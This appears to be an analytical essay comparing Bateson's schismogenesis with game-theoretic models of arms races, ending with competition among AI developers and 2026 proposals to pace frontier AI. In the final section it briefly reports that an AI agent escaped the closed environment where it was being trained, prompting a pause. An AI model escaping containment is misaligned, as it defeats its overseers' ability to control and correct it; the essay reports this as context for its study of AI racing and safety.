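The spiral model and the deterrence model drew opposite lessons from the rivalries of the twentieth century. The spiral model holds that when states mainly want security, threats between them provoke counter-threats rather than retreat. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation of this model. The deterrence model holds that an ambitious state presses on until somebody stops it and sees concessions as weakness. The spiral model is usually associated with the First World War, and the deterrence model with the Second.

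Each model can be correct about a different kind of opponent. The table shows the payoffs of two possible rivals, one fearful and one ambitious. The fearful rival has the stag hunt payoffs. The ambitious rival would like to exploit a weaker state, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but would lose 3 points in a clash, perhaps because a clash would mean war.

| What this side does | Fearful rival holds back | Fearful rival presses | Ambitious rival holds back | Ambitious rival presses |
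|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Stands firm | −1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |

If this side stands firm, the fearful rival does better by pressing (0 against −1), and the ambitious rival does better by holding back (−1 against −3). If this side holds back, the fearful rival does better by holding back too, and the ambitious rival does better by pressing. The two rivals' best replies are therefore opposite in both cases. The ambitious rival is playing Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses face.

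Firmness deters the ambitious rival only because a clash would be worse for the rival than backing down. If backing down were worse, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, the rival would press in any case. Firmness would still protect the state that stood firm, but it would not calm either side. Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, reach a similar result with a model of bargaining. Toughness provokes toughness when conflict does little harm and the advantage of moving first is large, and otherwise it makes the other side back down. Economists call the first pattern "strategic complements", which is confusing here because the pattern is closer to what Bateson called symmetrical than to what he called complementary.

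Governments have mistaken frightened rivals for aggressive ones, and the reverse. When the US Senate was considering the North Atlantic Treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Senator Tom Connally agreed that only a state planning aggression had reason to fear it. If the Soviet government was merely frightened, they would have taken its objections as proof of aggressive intent. The British made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. They believed the First World War had been an avoidable accident, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances.

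### Costly signals

*Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd 2000) studies how two trustworthy states might prove themselves to each other when neither knows whether the other is hostile. Words are not enough, because a hostile state would say the same things. A trustworthy state needs a *costly signal*, a step that a hostile state would lose too much by copying. Kydd's central result is that reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation.

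Yoder and Haynes describe his model as a game in two rounds, with smaller stakes in the first. Each state is either benign, with stag hunt payoffs, or hostile, with prisoner's dilemma payoffs, and knows only its own type. If each thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the other is benign, neither state would hold back in a single round, because a benign state does so only when it is more than 50 per cent sure that the other is benign too.

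Now suppose that the first round counts half as much as the second, and that benign states hold back in the first round while hostile ones arm.

1. A benign state that holds back expects to lose 0.2 points in the first round, because its rival is probably hostile. But if the rival turns out to be benign, both hold back in the second round and get 2 each, which is worth 0.4 on average. The total is 0.2.
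2. If the benign state armed instead, it would get 0.1 on average in the first round and nothing in the second, since its rival would take it for hostile.
3. A hostile state that arms gets 0.2 on average in the first round and nothing after that.
4. If the hostile state pretended to be benign, it would lose 0.3 in the first round and gain 0.4 by cheating in the second, for a total of 0.1.

Each type does best by revealing itself, so two benign states learn that they can trust each other. This result depends on how much the first round counts relative to the second. If it counted a fifth as much, a hostile state would gain by pretending to be benign. If it counted equally, a benign state would find it too risky to hold back.

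Kydd argued that suitable stakes always exist, however little the two sides trust each other. That is true with these payoffs, but the range of suitable stakes becomes very narrow as trust falls. When trust is 20 per cent, the first round must count for 0.40 to 0.67 times as much as the second. When it is 10 per cent, the range is 0.20 to 0.25, and at 1 per cent it is 0.0200 to 0.0204. A government could not choose the size of its gesture that precisely, and its rival would also have to value the gesture in the same way.

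Yoder and Haynes tested the model in a laboratory experiment. Signals worked best when the stakes were intermediate, as Kydd had predicted, but cooperation was much rarer than the model implied. Pairs of benign players often competed, and low initial trust made cooperation harder whatever the stakes. The players knew their exact payoffs, which governments do not, so real signals may well be harder to read. But governments also have embassies and spies, and they can make many small gestures over several years.

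Researchers also disagree about how often such tragedies happen. Kydd concluded from a one-round model that spirals between states that both want security probably make up a small proportion of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky reply that this need not hold when the game is repeated and each side's mistakes are private. In their model, needless conflict can remain quite likely even when the chance of a mistake in any one round is close to zero.

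### How a rare danger can make everyone arm

Kydd's model has only two types of state, hostile and benign. In a one-round game with two types, benign states have no reason to arm if hostile ones are very rare. Baliga and Sjöström (2004) showed in *Arms Races and Negotiations* that when states instead differ by degrees of hostility, even the less hostile may arm when very hostile states are very rare.

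In their model, two states decide at the same time whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. A state that doesn't build while its rival does loses *d*. Building costs *c*, and a state that builds alone also gains a small advantage, *μ*. The cost *c* differs from state to state, and each state knows only its own. This cost can include political costs and benefits, such as a leader's pleasure in having the weapon. A state whose cost is less than *μ* is a committed armer, which builds regardless of what its rival does.

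Suppose that *d* is 10, *μ* is 0.08, and the cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8. Only 1 per cent of possible rivals are then committed armers, and the other 99 per cent would like nobody to build. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Committed armers build, so there is at least a 1 per cent chance that the rival will build.
2. That chance is enough to make a state build if its cost is below about 0.18. These states and the committed armers make up 2.2 per cent of the possible rivals.
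3. A 2.2 per cent chance is enough for any state with a cost below about 0.30, which brings the total to 3.8 per cent.
4. After ten steps the figure is 32 per cent, and after fifteen it is 100 per cent.

In this model, both states build arms, although it is almost certain that neither wanted to. The escalation happens in the planners' reasoning before anyone has built anything, whereas in a boasting match each boast answers one that somebody has actually made. Jervis thought that spirals happen partly because the people in them do not understand the process, and Bateson hoped that understanding would help an unhappy couple. The states in this model, however, arm because they understand the situation perfectly.

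The chain requires some states at every level of reluctance. Suppose 1 per cent of states are committed and the rest have costs between 4 and 8. A state with a cost of 4 would build only if it saw at least a 39.5 per cent chance that its rival would. It sees a 1 per cent chance, so it holds back, as do the states with higher costs. The argument therefore shows that a small fear can lead states to build in some circumstances. Whether it applies to two real governments depends on a spread of possible motives that nobody can measure.

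Talking can prevent an arms race, even though states can send any message without penalty and each wants its rival to hold back. Baliga and Sjöström divide states into very tough, fairly tough and normal, and let each send either a friendly or a hostile message before deciding whether to build weapons. In their solution, normal states send a friendly message sincerely, and very tough states send one to deceive. Fairly tough states send a hostile message because they most want to know what the other side will do. If both messages are hostile, neither side builds, since each now knows that the other is not very tough. If the messages differ, both build. If both are friendly, only the very tough states build.

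The friendly messages work because the fairly tough states do not send them. This leaves a gap in the senders' levels of reluctance, like the gap between the committed armers and everyone else in the previous example. If committed armers are rare enough, the chance of an arms race falls almost to zero.

The history fits these roles only loosely. Britain tried sincere friendliness in 1912, when Winston Churchill proposed a pause in building warships, and Germany refused. In 1935 Britain signed a naval agreement with Hitler, who had no intention of keeping it. Two governments also seem unlikely to exchange threats and then relax, as the fairly tough states do in the model. The model has another equilibrium, in which both sides ignore the messages. In a true prisoner's dilemma, where both sides are known to prefer arming, talk does not change the outcome.

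### Restraint without a treaty

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued in a 1960 essay, published in the *Arms Control* special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, that rivals could cooperate without trust or signed agreements. The superpowers had some interests in common however much they disliked each other. Neither wanted a false alarm to start a war, and both would be safer if striking first brought less advantage. Schelling suspected that pretending to trust each other would only get in the way. He remarked that ancient despots had kept the peace by exchanging hostages.

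Schelling's main example was the pause in nuclear testing then under way. The two governments had been negotiating a treaty in Geneva without success, but both had apparently stopped testing for some time, with no inspections or signed document. Each side probably held back because it expected that if it resumed testing, the other would too. This threat of retaliation also makes restraint stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He noticed the same kind of restraint in bomber patrols, which kept to lines that the other side could presumably recognise.

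An unwritten limit has to be simple, since nobody can look up the details. Schelling thought a complete halt to nuclear testing would last longer than a partial halt that allowed tests of some sizes of bomb, because either side might honestly misjudge where the partial limit lay. For the same reason, he expected a rule against using any nuclear weapons in a limited war to last longer than a rule allowing only small ones.

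He also argued that accurate information could slow a race. Suppose each side feels safe as long as its rival has less than twice as many missiles. If one has 100 and the other 150, and both know it, neither needs to build more. But if the first side thinks its rival may have as many as 400, it will want more than 200.

Schelling saw several weaknesses in this approach. A satellite might warn of an attack one year and pick out targets the next, so a limit that helped both sides could soon harm one of them. Governments also send mixed messages, through press leaks and budget speeches as well as diplomats. The testing pause ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing. But Kennedy's conditional promise in 1963 not to test in the atmosphere had the form that Schelling described.

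### Fights and games

Schelling assumes that governments calculate, whereas Richardson assumes that they only react. The game theorist Rapoport, who found Richardson's fit with the pre-war budgets unimpressive, based his book *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) on this difference. In a *fight*, each party reacts to what the other has just done and treats the opponent as a nuisance to drive off or destroy. Richardson's equations describe fights. In a *game*, each party looks ahead and chooses the move that suits it best, given what the opponent is likely to do. The players need each other and accept the same rules. This acceptance is close to what Bateson disliked about game theory, since he thought the rules were often the problem. In a *debate*, each party tries to change how the opponent sees things.

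A fight and a game may produce the same chart of weapons, but they differ in when each side responds. If a rival convincingly announced that it would scrap half its missiles in five years, a calculating government would cut its own long-term orders now, while a reacting one would wait until the missiles were gone. By this test, the American planners who overestimated future Soviet missiles in the 1950s were calculating, although from a bad forecast. The taunted Iatmul initiators are harder to place, since they may have just reacted or may have judged that they would lose standing by being lenient.

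Foresight does not always produce better results. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, two perfectly rational states both arm and get 0 points. Suppose instead that two states play every year, each copying the other's previous move. If both begin by holding back, they keep doing so and each get 1 point a year. If only one begins by arming, they take turns exploiting each other and average half a point a year. If both begin by arming, they arm every year and get 0 points.

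## What schismogenesis adds to game theory and what it lacks

A payoff table fixes what the players want before play begins. Bateson's main objection to game theory was that rivalry changes what people want, and that using the theory could speed up the change. In his 1949 essay on Bali, he compared the players in John von Neumann's games with real people. The players value one thing, such as money, and always prefer more of it. People, like other mammals, need many things at once, can't replace oxygen with an amino acid, and may suffer from too much of something. The players are also perfectly intelligent from the start, whereas people learn, and the rules of the game become part of their characters. The players can't go bankrupt or get bored, so a loser can go on losing for ever.

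People have many needs, but Bateson thought that competition can make them pursue one thing above all. Once they recognise a situation as a contest, their mixed values shrink to a single scale. For example, two neighbours might garden for the flowers, the shade and somewhere to sit, but care only about size once the village starts a prize for the largest marrow.

*Schizophrenic Techniques*, an article on cybernetics and the human sciences, quotes a letter of 22 September 1952 in which Bateson put the objection more sharply to the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Bateson accepted that von Neumann had to work out a static theory before anyone could attempt a theory of change. But he wrote that applying the theory strengthens the players' belief in its competitive premises, so they find it harder to imagine dealing with each other differently. He expected the long-run effects to go in a "paranoidal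 direction". He conceded that the Rand Corporation, a think tank that advised the US Air Force, probably gave useful short-term advice on intercepting hostile aircraft or "bamboozling hostile diplomats".

In the 1966 lecture "From Versailles to Cybernetics", Bateson said that the state departments of several nations were using game theory and computers to decide policy. They identified what seemed to be the rules of international affairs, entered the distribution of weapons and grievances, and asked the computer for their next move. He argued that a government that follows the computer's advice endorses the rules it fed in, and that if its rivals do the same, the rules become more and more rigid. He thought the real problem was how to change the rules.

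Game theory itself can show how this might happen. Suppose two states are in a stag hunt, in which each would choose not to arm if it expected the other not to. Analysts on both sides wrongly enter the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, in which arming is always better. Both computers calculate that arming is best, so both states arm. They get 0 points each instead of 2, and the result doesn't reveal the mistake, because two states in a prisoner's dilemma would also have armed. Arming also gives each government new evidence that the other is the sort of state that arms.

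### Did strategists use the theory?

Bateson was probably wrong about how governments made their decisions. *A Survey of Game Theory Models on Peace and War* (O'Neill, 1990) calls the influence of game theory on nuclear strategy a myth. O'Neill found hardly any models of international affairs from the 1940s and 1950s that stated their assumptions precisely and worked out each side's best strategy. A survey of 177 American nuclear strategists outside government found only two mathematicians. Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, estimated in 1965 that its reports might fill twenty feet of shelf, but that he could count on one hand the pages that discussed any concept from game theory.

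By contrast, *Explaining the Long Peace* describes game models as finding "wide currency" among strategic analysts and provoking a backlash. Even Oskar Morgenstern, who had founded game theory with von Neumann, joined the backlash. The two accounts may use different standards, since O'Neill leaves out unsolved payoff tables and loose comparisons with poker.

Game theory's military uses were mostly tactical. In the late 1940s, mathematicians at Rand studied duels in which firing early makes a hit less likely and waiting may let the opponent fire first. The most urgent case was a fighter closing on an atomic bomber. Bateson's letter was therefore nearly right about aircraft, but there is little evidence that game theory was guiding the diplomats.

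Rapoport made a more careful version of the complaint. According to O'Neill, he argued that the mere existence of a formal theory of conflict encouraged people to expect that reasoning alone could solve nuclear dilemmas. People can also hold competitive premises without any mathematics. For example, the British officers who wrote about Persian railways in 1903 never considered that neither side might build them.

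Thomassen thinks Bateson's concept of schismogenesis explains arms races better than the security dilemma does, because it presents a race as a system that works and yet harms everyone in it, whereas realists (scholars who see states as seeking power and safety with no authority above them) accept the race as rational. But in the prisoner's dilemma, too, each player chooses sensibly and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, so if schismogenesis adds anything to game theory, it must be something else.

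### Do rivals come to want different things?

The most plausible addition schismogenesis makes to game theory is the idea that cumulative interaction changes what the parties want. In standard games, a state may learn about its rival, but its own preferences stay the same. Bateson defined schismogenesis as a change in norms, so two rivals that at first wanted safety may come to want to win.

Laboratory evidence comes from the dollar auction, in which people bid for a sum of money and the two highest bidders both pay, though only the highest gets the prize. Hafenbrädl and Woike, in *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, ran three experiments on this game with 1,229 participants. With no preparation, most people, including experienced managers, bid more than the prize was worth. Hafenbrädl and Woike explain this by "competitive arousal", a heated state in which people care less about what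 they gain than about beating the other bidder. They also describe an earlier demonstration with about 70 students in an executive business course, who bid a $20 note up to $2,000. (The winner did not have to pay it all, and the bidders may have guessed as much.)

Overbidding does not prove that anyone's wants have changed, however. Suppose the prize is €10, one bidder has offered €9 and a rival has just offered €10. If the first bidder stops, he loses €9. If he bids €11 and the rival stops, he loses only €1. If the rival continues and he then gives up, he loses €11. Bidding again makes sense if he sees at least one chance in five that the rival will stop. The same is true when the bids are €99 and €100, because each new bid still risks €2 more for a chance of being €8 better off. Someone who cares only about money could therefore keep bidding without limit, as long as he still sees that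 much chance of the rival stopping.

Hafenbrädl and Woike also tested ways of preventing escalation. Setting a limit in advance did not work. A change of motive could explain this, since a bidder who has come to want to win may ignore a limit he chose calmly. But a bidder who reasons one step at a time would also break his limit.

Game theorists can reply, as O'Neill points out, that the modeller is free to choose what the players care about. In his model of nuclear escalation, the players act out of passing anger and fear. Evolutionary game theory goes further by letting behaviour spread through a population. *A Mathematical Model for Behavioral Changes by Pair Interactions* derives the theory's equations from a special case of imitation between people who meet in pairs. If people play the prisoner's dilemma with random partners and copy whoever does better, those who arm always earn a point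 more, so arming spreads to everyone. In the stag hunt, arming spreads only if more than half of the people already arm.

In this example, though, the share of people who arm changes while the payoffs stay the same, which is only half of what Bateson described. To include the other half, a modeller could add spite to the payoffs. Suppose two states in a stag hunt each subtract a fraction *s* of the other's points from their own. Mutual restraint is then worth 2 − 2*s*, and arming alone is worth 1 + *s*. Once *s* passes one-third, arming alone is worth more than mutual restraint, and the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. Inspections could have stopped the race before that point by reassuring both sides, but reassurance would no longer be enough.

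So game theory can represent the change, but the modeller has to decide how *s* grows. Schismogenesis supplies the hypothesis that *s* rises with each hostile exchange. If this were true, the same remedy could work early in a rivalry and fail later.

### Reaction without calculation

Bateson borrowed Richardson's equations, which describe nations that do not stop to think. Treating rivals as merely reacting might seem to set both men apart from game theorists.

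An experiment by Takagi, Bagnato and Burdet (2016), *Facing the partner influences exchanges in force*, comes close to pure reaction. Pairs of strangers sat side by side with a curtain between them. A robotic lever pressed one person's finger, and that person tried to pass on the same force to the other, who tried to return it, for six exchanges. Shergill and colleagues had earlier seen forces rise in exchanges of this kind and attributed the rise to people pressing harder than they had been pressed, which would imply a rise without end.

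When Takagi and colleagues started some exchanges at much higher forces, the force fell to around 2 or 3 newtons and settled there. People gave back more than they had received when the force was weak and less when it was strong, so the exchange moved toward a stable level. When the partners faced each other, 22 of 30 people pressed much more gently than they had been pressed, and the force quickly faded. In each pair, either both partners did this or neither did.

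Nobody in this experiment was trying to win, so it provides little evidence about rivals. It does show that two people can respond to each other in kind, without calculating any advantage, and still not escalate.

A reply that looks like a reflex may also come from calculation. Suppose a state wants 10 more units of arms than its rival's *y* but dislikes paying for its own *x*. If it chooses *x* to minimize (*y* + 10 − *x*)² + 0.25*x*², the result is *x* = 0.8*y* + 8. An observer would see a state that adds 0.8 of a unit for each unit its rival adds, and that would keep 8 units even if the rival had none. The first response corresponds to Richardson's threat term and the second to his grievance term. Two such states would settle at 40 units each. *Nash Equilibrium Strategies for the Problem of Armament Race and Control* proves a more general result for a race with many stages. If both sides'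 costs are quadratic, as in this example, the best strategies have the same structure as Richardson's model, and a researcher could predict his coefficients from the costs.

A government may also follow a simple rule because calculating is slow or unreliable. O'Neill describes a model in which each side chooses in advance how strongly it will respond to the other's aggressiveness. He also reports finding that players sometimes do worse when they look further ahead.

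One way to tell habit from calculation is to see how a state responds when the burden of arming changes. If the weight on cost in the example doubled, the calculating state would reply with two-thirds of a unit instead of 0.8, and the resting level would fall from 40 to 20. A state acting from habit would carry on as before, at least for a while. But this test would not count for or against Bateson in particular, because the idea of rivals who don't think belongs more to Richardson. Bateson insisted that people respond to what they think an act means, and interpreting an act already takes some thought.

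### Two responses to weakness

Bateson predicted that a symmetrical rival relaxes when the other side looks weaker, while a complementary one keeps pushing. Game theory produces the same contrast by giving fearful and ambitious states different payoffs.

Game theory can even explain why the strong would attack the weak after both reveal their strength. O'Neill describes a model by Joel Sobel in which two aggressive governments know their own strength and can prove it to each other. A strong government does so because a rival might mistake it for an average one and attack. Those that stay silent now look weaker, so the next strongest prove their strength too, and so on. In some versions both governments end up revealing their strength and the stronger attacks the weaker, though both would have been better off if neither had revealed anything.

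The two approaches still explain the response to weakness differently. In these games, it comes from a state's own payoffs, so a state that likes exploiting weakness should exploit every weak neighbour. For Bateson, it comes from the relationship between the states, so a state might press one weak neighbour, with which it had developed a pattern of dominance, and leave another alone. A historian could look for such cases, though a game theorist might reply that the two neighbours had different things worth taking.

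Schismogenesis may be more useful on the question of how rivals read a show of strength. Another model that O'Neill describes, by Barry Nalebuff, gives a state the chance to make some display of toughness. The display is worth a quarter of a point, and its cost, which only the state itself knows, is anywhere between 0 and 1. Others think better of a state the lower they believe its cost to be, and this reputation is worth up to half a point. The game has more than one solution:

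- States act if their cost is below one-half, and others take the display as a sign of strength.
- No state acts, because others would see the display as a weak state's eagerness to prove itself.

The payoffs do not determine which of these solutions occurs. Theorists have added rules about which beliefs are reasonable, and these rules exclude the second solution. Whether real governments reason this way is a question for historians, and O'Neill notes that few scholars have examined how rivals received such messages. Bateson's concept of *ethos* addresses this gap because it concerns which displays people expect and which they find embarrassing. But he never explained how to work out a foreign ministry's ethos before a crisis.

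### Changing the rules

In the 1966 lecture, Bateson pointed out that the weather never changes the setting of a thermostat. He thought most events in international politics were like the weather, and that the important ones changed the setting, meaning the attitudes of the parties. A proposal to change the rules is also a different kind of message from a move within them, as "Let's play chess" is not a move in chess. He thought this difference was why people have always considered treachery in a truce worse than trickery in battle.

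Bateson's essay on Bali describes one arrangement for changing rules. He imagined adding an umpire to one of von Neumann's games, with the power to alter the rules or the odds so that no player went bankrupt. The umpire would be in more or less continual conflict with the players, who would each be trying to get as much as they could. He then replaced the umpire with a council of all the players, who would compete in their daily lives but in council would want to keep the game going. This was his sketch of a Balinese village. It is also roughly the position of states that compete with each other and sign treaties.

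Game theorists can reasonably say that they have been designing rules of this kind for decades. In the 1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency paid many leading theorists to study bargaining over arms. Several authors have developed a proposal in which each side sorts its weapons into piles and the other side picks which pile to scrap. A side that felt weaker afterwards could only blame its own sorting. Talks on banning nuclear tests stalled because the Americans wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. Other studies then examined when an inspector with only a few visits should use one, and one study found that an inspector gains by committing publicly to a strategy before seeing the evidence.

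O'Neill proved that better inspections can leave the inspector less sure that an alarm means cheating. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival is cheating, and an inspection catches 80 per cent of cheats but gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time. After an alarm, the chance that the rival is guilty is about 67 per cent. Now suppose a better inspection catches 95 per cent of cheats and gives a false alarm only 5 per cent of the time, and the risk of being caught cuts the chance of cheating to 2 per cent. After an alarm, the chance of guilt is then only 28 per cent. If officials go on treating alarms as they did when cheating was more likely, a treaty that works could produce a quarrel.

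Bateson's complaint therefore applies only to using game theory to work out the best move in a game that nobody has questioned. A treaty of this kind still leaves the parties' wants as they are and makes restraint serve their interests, whereas Bateson hoped that the parties would come to want something else. He did not explain how anyone could bring that about, and in 1966 he spoke only of "a dim hope" that people would use the new understanding honestly.

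### What the concept leaves out

Schismogenesis has no agreed measure. Game theorists have proposed formulas for things like resolve and the temptation to strike first, but Bateson left no formula for how far a rivalry has gone. In a laboratory, at least, a researcher could offer each party the chance to give up one point to make the rival lose three. Anyone whose spite, *s*, is above one-third would accept, so repeating the offer over several weeks would show whether *s* was rising.

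The concept also does not explain when escalation begins. Many equals trade boasts or compete for customers for years without escalating, and Bateson did not identify a threshold that separates them from those who escalate. The stag hunt has such a threshold, the level of trust below which a state arms. Studies of auctions suggest possible triggers to test, such as time pressure and a sense of rivalry, but the contests studied last only minutes.

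A more serious gap is that Bateson said little about real conflicts of interest. O'Neill describes a 1968 model by Reinhard Selten and John Mayberry, in which two countries pay a constant price for weapons and divide a prize according to how many each has. If the prize is worth 100, each does best to spend 25 when the other does. They end up with 25 each, when they could have had 50 each by splitting the prize without arming. If the prize doubles in value, so does the spending. The two countries have armed against each other, but their norms have not changed, and there has been no runaway. Someone who thought only of schismogenesis might try to improve their relationship when the countries needed to settle who owned what.

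Critics can also argue that the concept is untestable because it fits any quarrel after the fact. Thomassen, for example, finds strong elements of both forms in the conflict between Israelis and Palestinians. If the term covers rivals who grow alike, rivals who grow apart and rivals who do some of each, it excludes hardly any lasting quarrel. Bateson's account of restraints makes testing harder still, because it lets an analyst attribute any levelling off to restraints and any continued escalation to restraints that were too weak.

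Game theory has a similar weakness. O'Neill observes that a game model of a past event does not count as a prediction, because the outcome is already known. Game theorists often modelled the German defeat near Avranches in 1944 to show how astutely the American commander had anticipated the enemy. Documents released later revealed that the Allies had intercepted Hitler's message to his general. But a game, once written down, rules out some outcomes, so critics know what would count against it. Supporters of schismogenesis could give critics the same kind of test by stating in advance which norm they expect to change, how they will measure the change, and what would hold it back.

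### Observations that could separate them

The most obvious test is whether the race stops when two rivals can each verify that they are level. In a stag hunt it should, once each side also trusts the other to stay level. Bateson's 1949 formula, in which each side responds to the other's lead, also implies that the race ends at parity. But his theory of deutero-learning, in which rivals learn to expect a contest, implies that the race may continue, because neither side takes parity as a reason to relax.

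New START kept American and Russian long-range forces within equal limits even as relations between the two governments got much worse, especially after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. This counts against the expectation that weapons and hostility rise together. But the treaty expired only in February 2026, so it is too early to tell whether parity will hold without it.

The dollar auction seems to be evidence against this, because people overbid even though every bid is public. But a tie is impossible in this game, so it shows only that information is not enough when one side must lose. A race that continued at parity would not refute game theory either. In O'Neill's model, both superpowers know that extra warheads are useless, and each knows that the other knows it. But neither is sure that the other credits it with knowing this. For some patterns of belief, both keep building.

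The two accounts should differ more clearly when the original quarrel ends. In the contest for a prize, spending falls to nothing once the prize is gone. If rivalry has changed what the parties want, they should keep competing for some time, perhaps over things neither cared about before. The long plateau in the American stockpile after the Soviet collapse fits this prediction, but bureaucratic habit or caution would explain it equally well.

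Another test is how people treat strangers. If people learn to expect contests, someone who has just been through a bitter rivalry should be readier to escalate with a new partner. In a standard game, the earlier rivalry should matter only if it has taught the player something about what people like the newcomer will do. Hafenbrädl and Woike's results go against the simple form of Bateson's idea. Participants who had already been through the same kind of auction, or one with a similar structure, were able to avoid escalating the next time. Seeing what had happened to other people also helped. These participants had learned that the situation was a trap, and had not become more combative.

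That somewhat supports Bateson's hope that an unhappy couple might benefit from understanding their pattern. It is weaker evidence against deutero-learning, because the auctions were short and the losses were small and obvious. Iatmul men had years to learn what a rival was, and their audience admired them for their rivalry. A fairer experiment would keep the same pairs competing for weeks, let some of them win admiration for competing, and then have each person deal with a stranger.

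## Competition over AI between developers and between states

People who build advanced AI systems often call their work a race, as do many American officials. This makes AI development an obvious case for schismogenesis, but almost nobody has applied the concept to it. *Schismogenesis*, an entry on the You On AI Field Guide website, uses the term for public debate about AI, which supposedly lacks a naven to contain its tensions. *Runaway Coevolution*, in the same guide, has one line about an "institutional arms race". Neither entry traces how companies or governments react to one another, which Bateson's definition requires. The comparison therefore has to start from what the companies and governments have done.

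### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents the best-known formal model of AI competition, which does not include escalation. In the model, several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of care, *s*, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Care takes time, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s*. Otherwise there is a disaster that is equally bad for everyone.

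A team gets 1 point if it wins safely, 1 − *e* if another team wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. The number *e* measures enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when it is 1, a rival's victory is as bad for the team as a disaster.

Suppose that there are two teams, and both know that one is ahead by an amount *d*.

1. If the leader takes care *s*, the follower can win only by taking slightly less care than *s* − *d*. Winning this way is worth almost *s* − *d* points.
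2. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*).
3. Cutting corners therefore pays whenever *s* is greater than *d*/*e*.
4. The leader knows this, so it takes care of exactly *d*/*e*, the most it can take without tempting the follower. If its lead is larger than *e*, it can take complete care.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.25, the leading team's level of care is 0.8, and the chance of disaster is 20 per cent. If enmity is 0.5 and the lead is the same, the chance is 60 per cent. Two teams that are exactly tied take no care.

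Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information about the teams' capabilities raises the risk of disaster. Suppose that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, and that enmity is 0.5. If neither team knows even its own capability, each chooses a care level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If both teams learn both capabilities before they choose, the lead is one-sixth on average, so average care falls to one-third and the chance of disaster rises to about 67 per cent. Teams that know they are nearly level can see that taking less care would change the result, which they couldn't tell without that information. In Schelling's missile example, information reduced the danger because both sides could feel safe at once, whereas only one team can win this race.

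The number of teams matters too. Five teams in the dark would each take care of only 0.2.

The model covers a single decision, so nothing accumulates and enmity never changes. Bateson's theory suggests that rivalry itself would raise enmity. In the example with a lead of 0.2, a rise in enmity from 0.25 to 0.5 triples the risk of disaster, although neither team's ability to build AI has changed. The model also assumes one winner and one prize. In practice several companies sell AI systems of similar quality, which should make the temptation to neglect safety weaker than the model implies, at least until somebody believes a lead will be permanent.

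### The companies propose to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing down automated AI research, and said that each company and each country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. This is insider testimony that the pace of AI development is partly a reaction to rivals.

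In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. That month, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an AI agent escaped the closed environment where the company was training it. OpenAI has since said the pause came "at a real competitive cost", as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

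In the next exchange, on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, disclosed the company's perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). *Perplexity* measures how badly a language model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. A lower figure is better. Pachocki acknowledged that competitors could now see more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. He proposed "common limits" that no developer would cross until people had become better at understanding and monitoring what AI systems do.

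Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that pretraining loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year since then.

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

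A few hours later Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and that nobody pass a limit without first showing that adequate safeguards are in place. They did not say what the first limit should be or who would check that companies kept to it.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan criticised the proposed measure but offered to work on shared measures. He also published Anthropic's own loss curve, writing that he was "responding in kind".

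Those three words are the clearest evidence in this exchange of one company reacting to another. An Iatmul initiator similarly told Bateson that taunts had made his side hit harder, but Kaplan was answering a disclosure with a disclosure. The order of events on 30 November is much weaker evidence, because a proposal for industry-wide limits takes more than a few hours to prepare and Pachocki had already made a version of it eight days earlier.

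In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, this exchange of figures would be dangerous, because each company can now see more exactly how close its rival is. But companies can't keep to a common limit without a common measure, so the exchange will probably help only if a limit follows.

### Finding something to count

Warheads are fairly easy to count, but AI companies have no agreed unit for setting limits. Kaplan's first objection to using pretraining loss is that it doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

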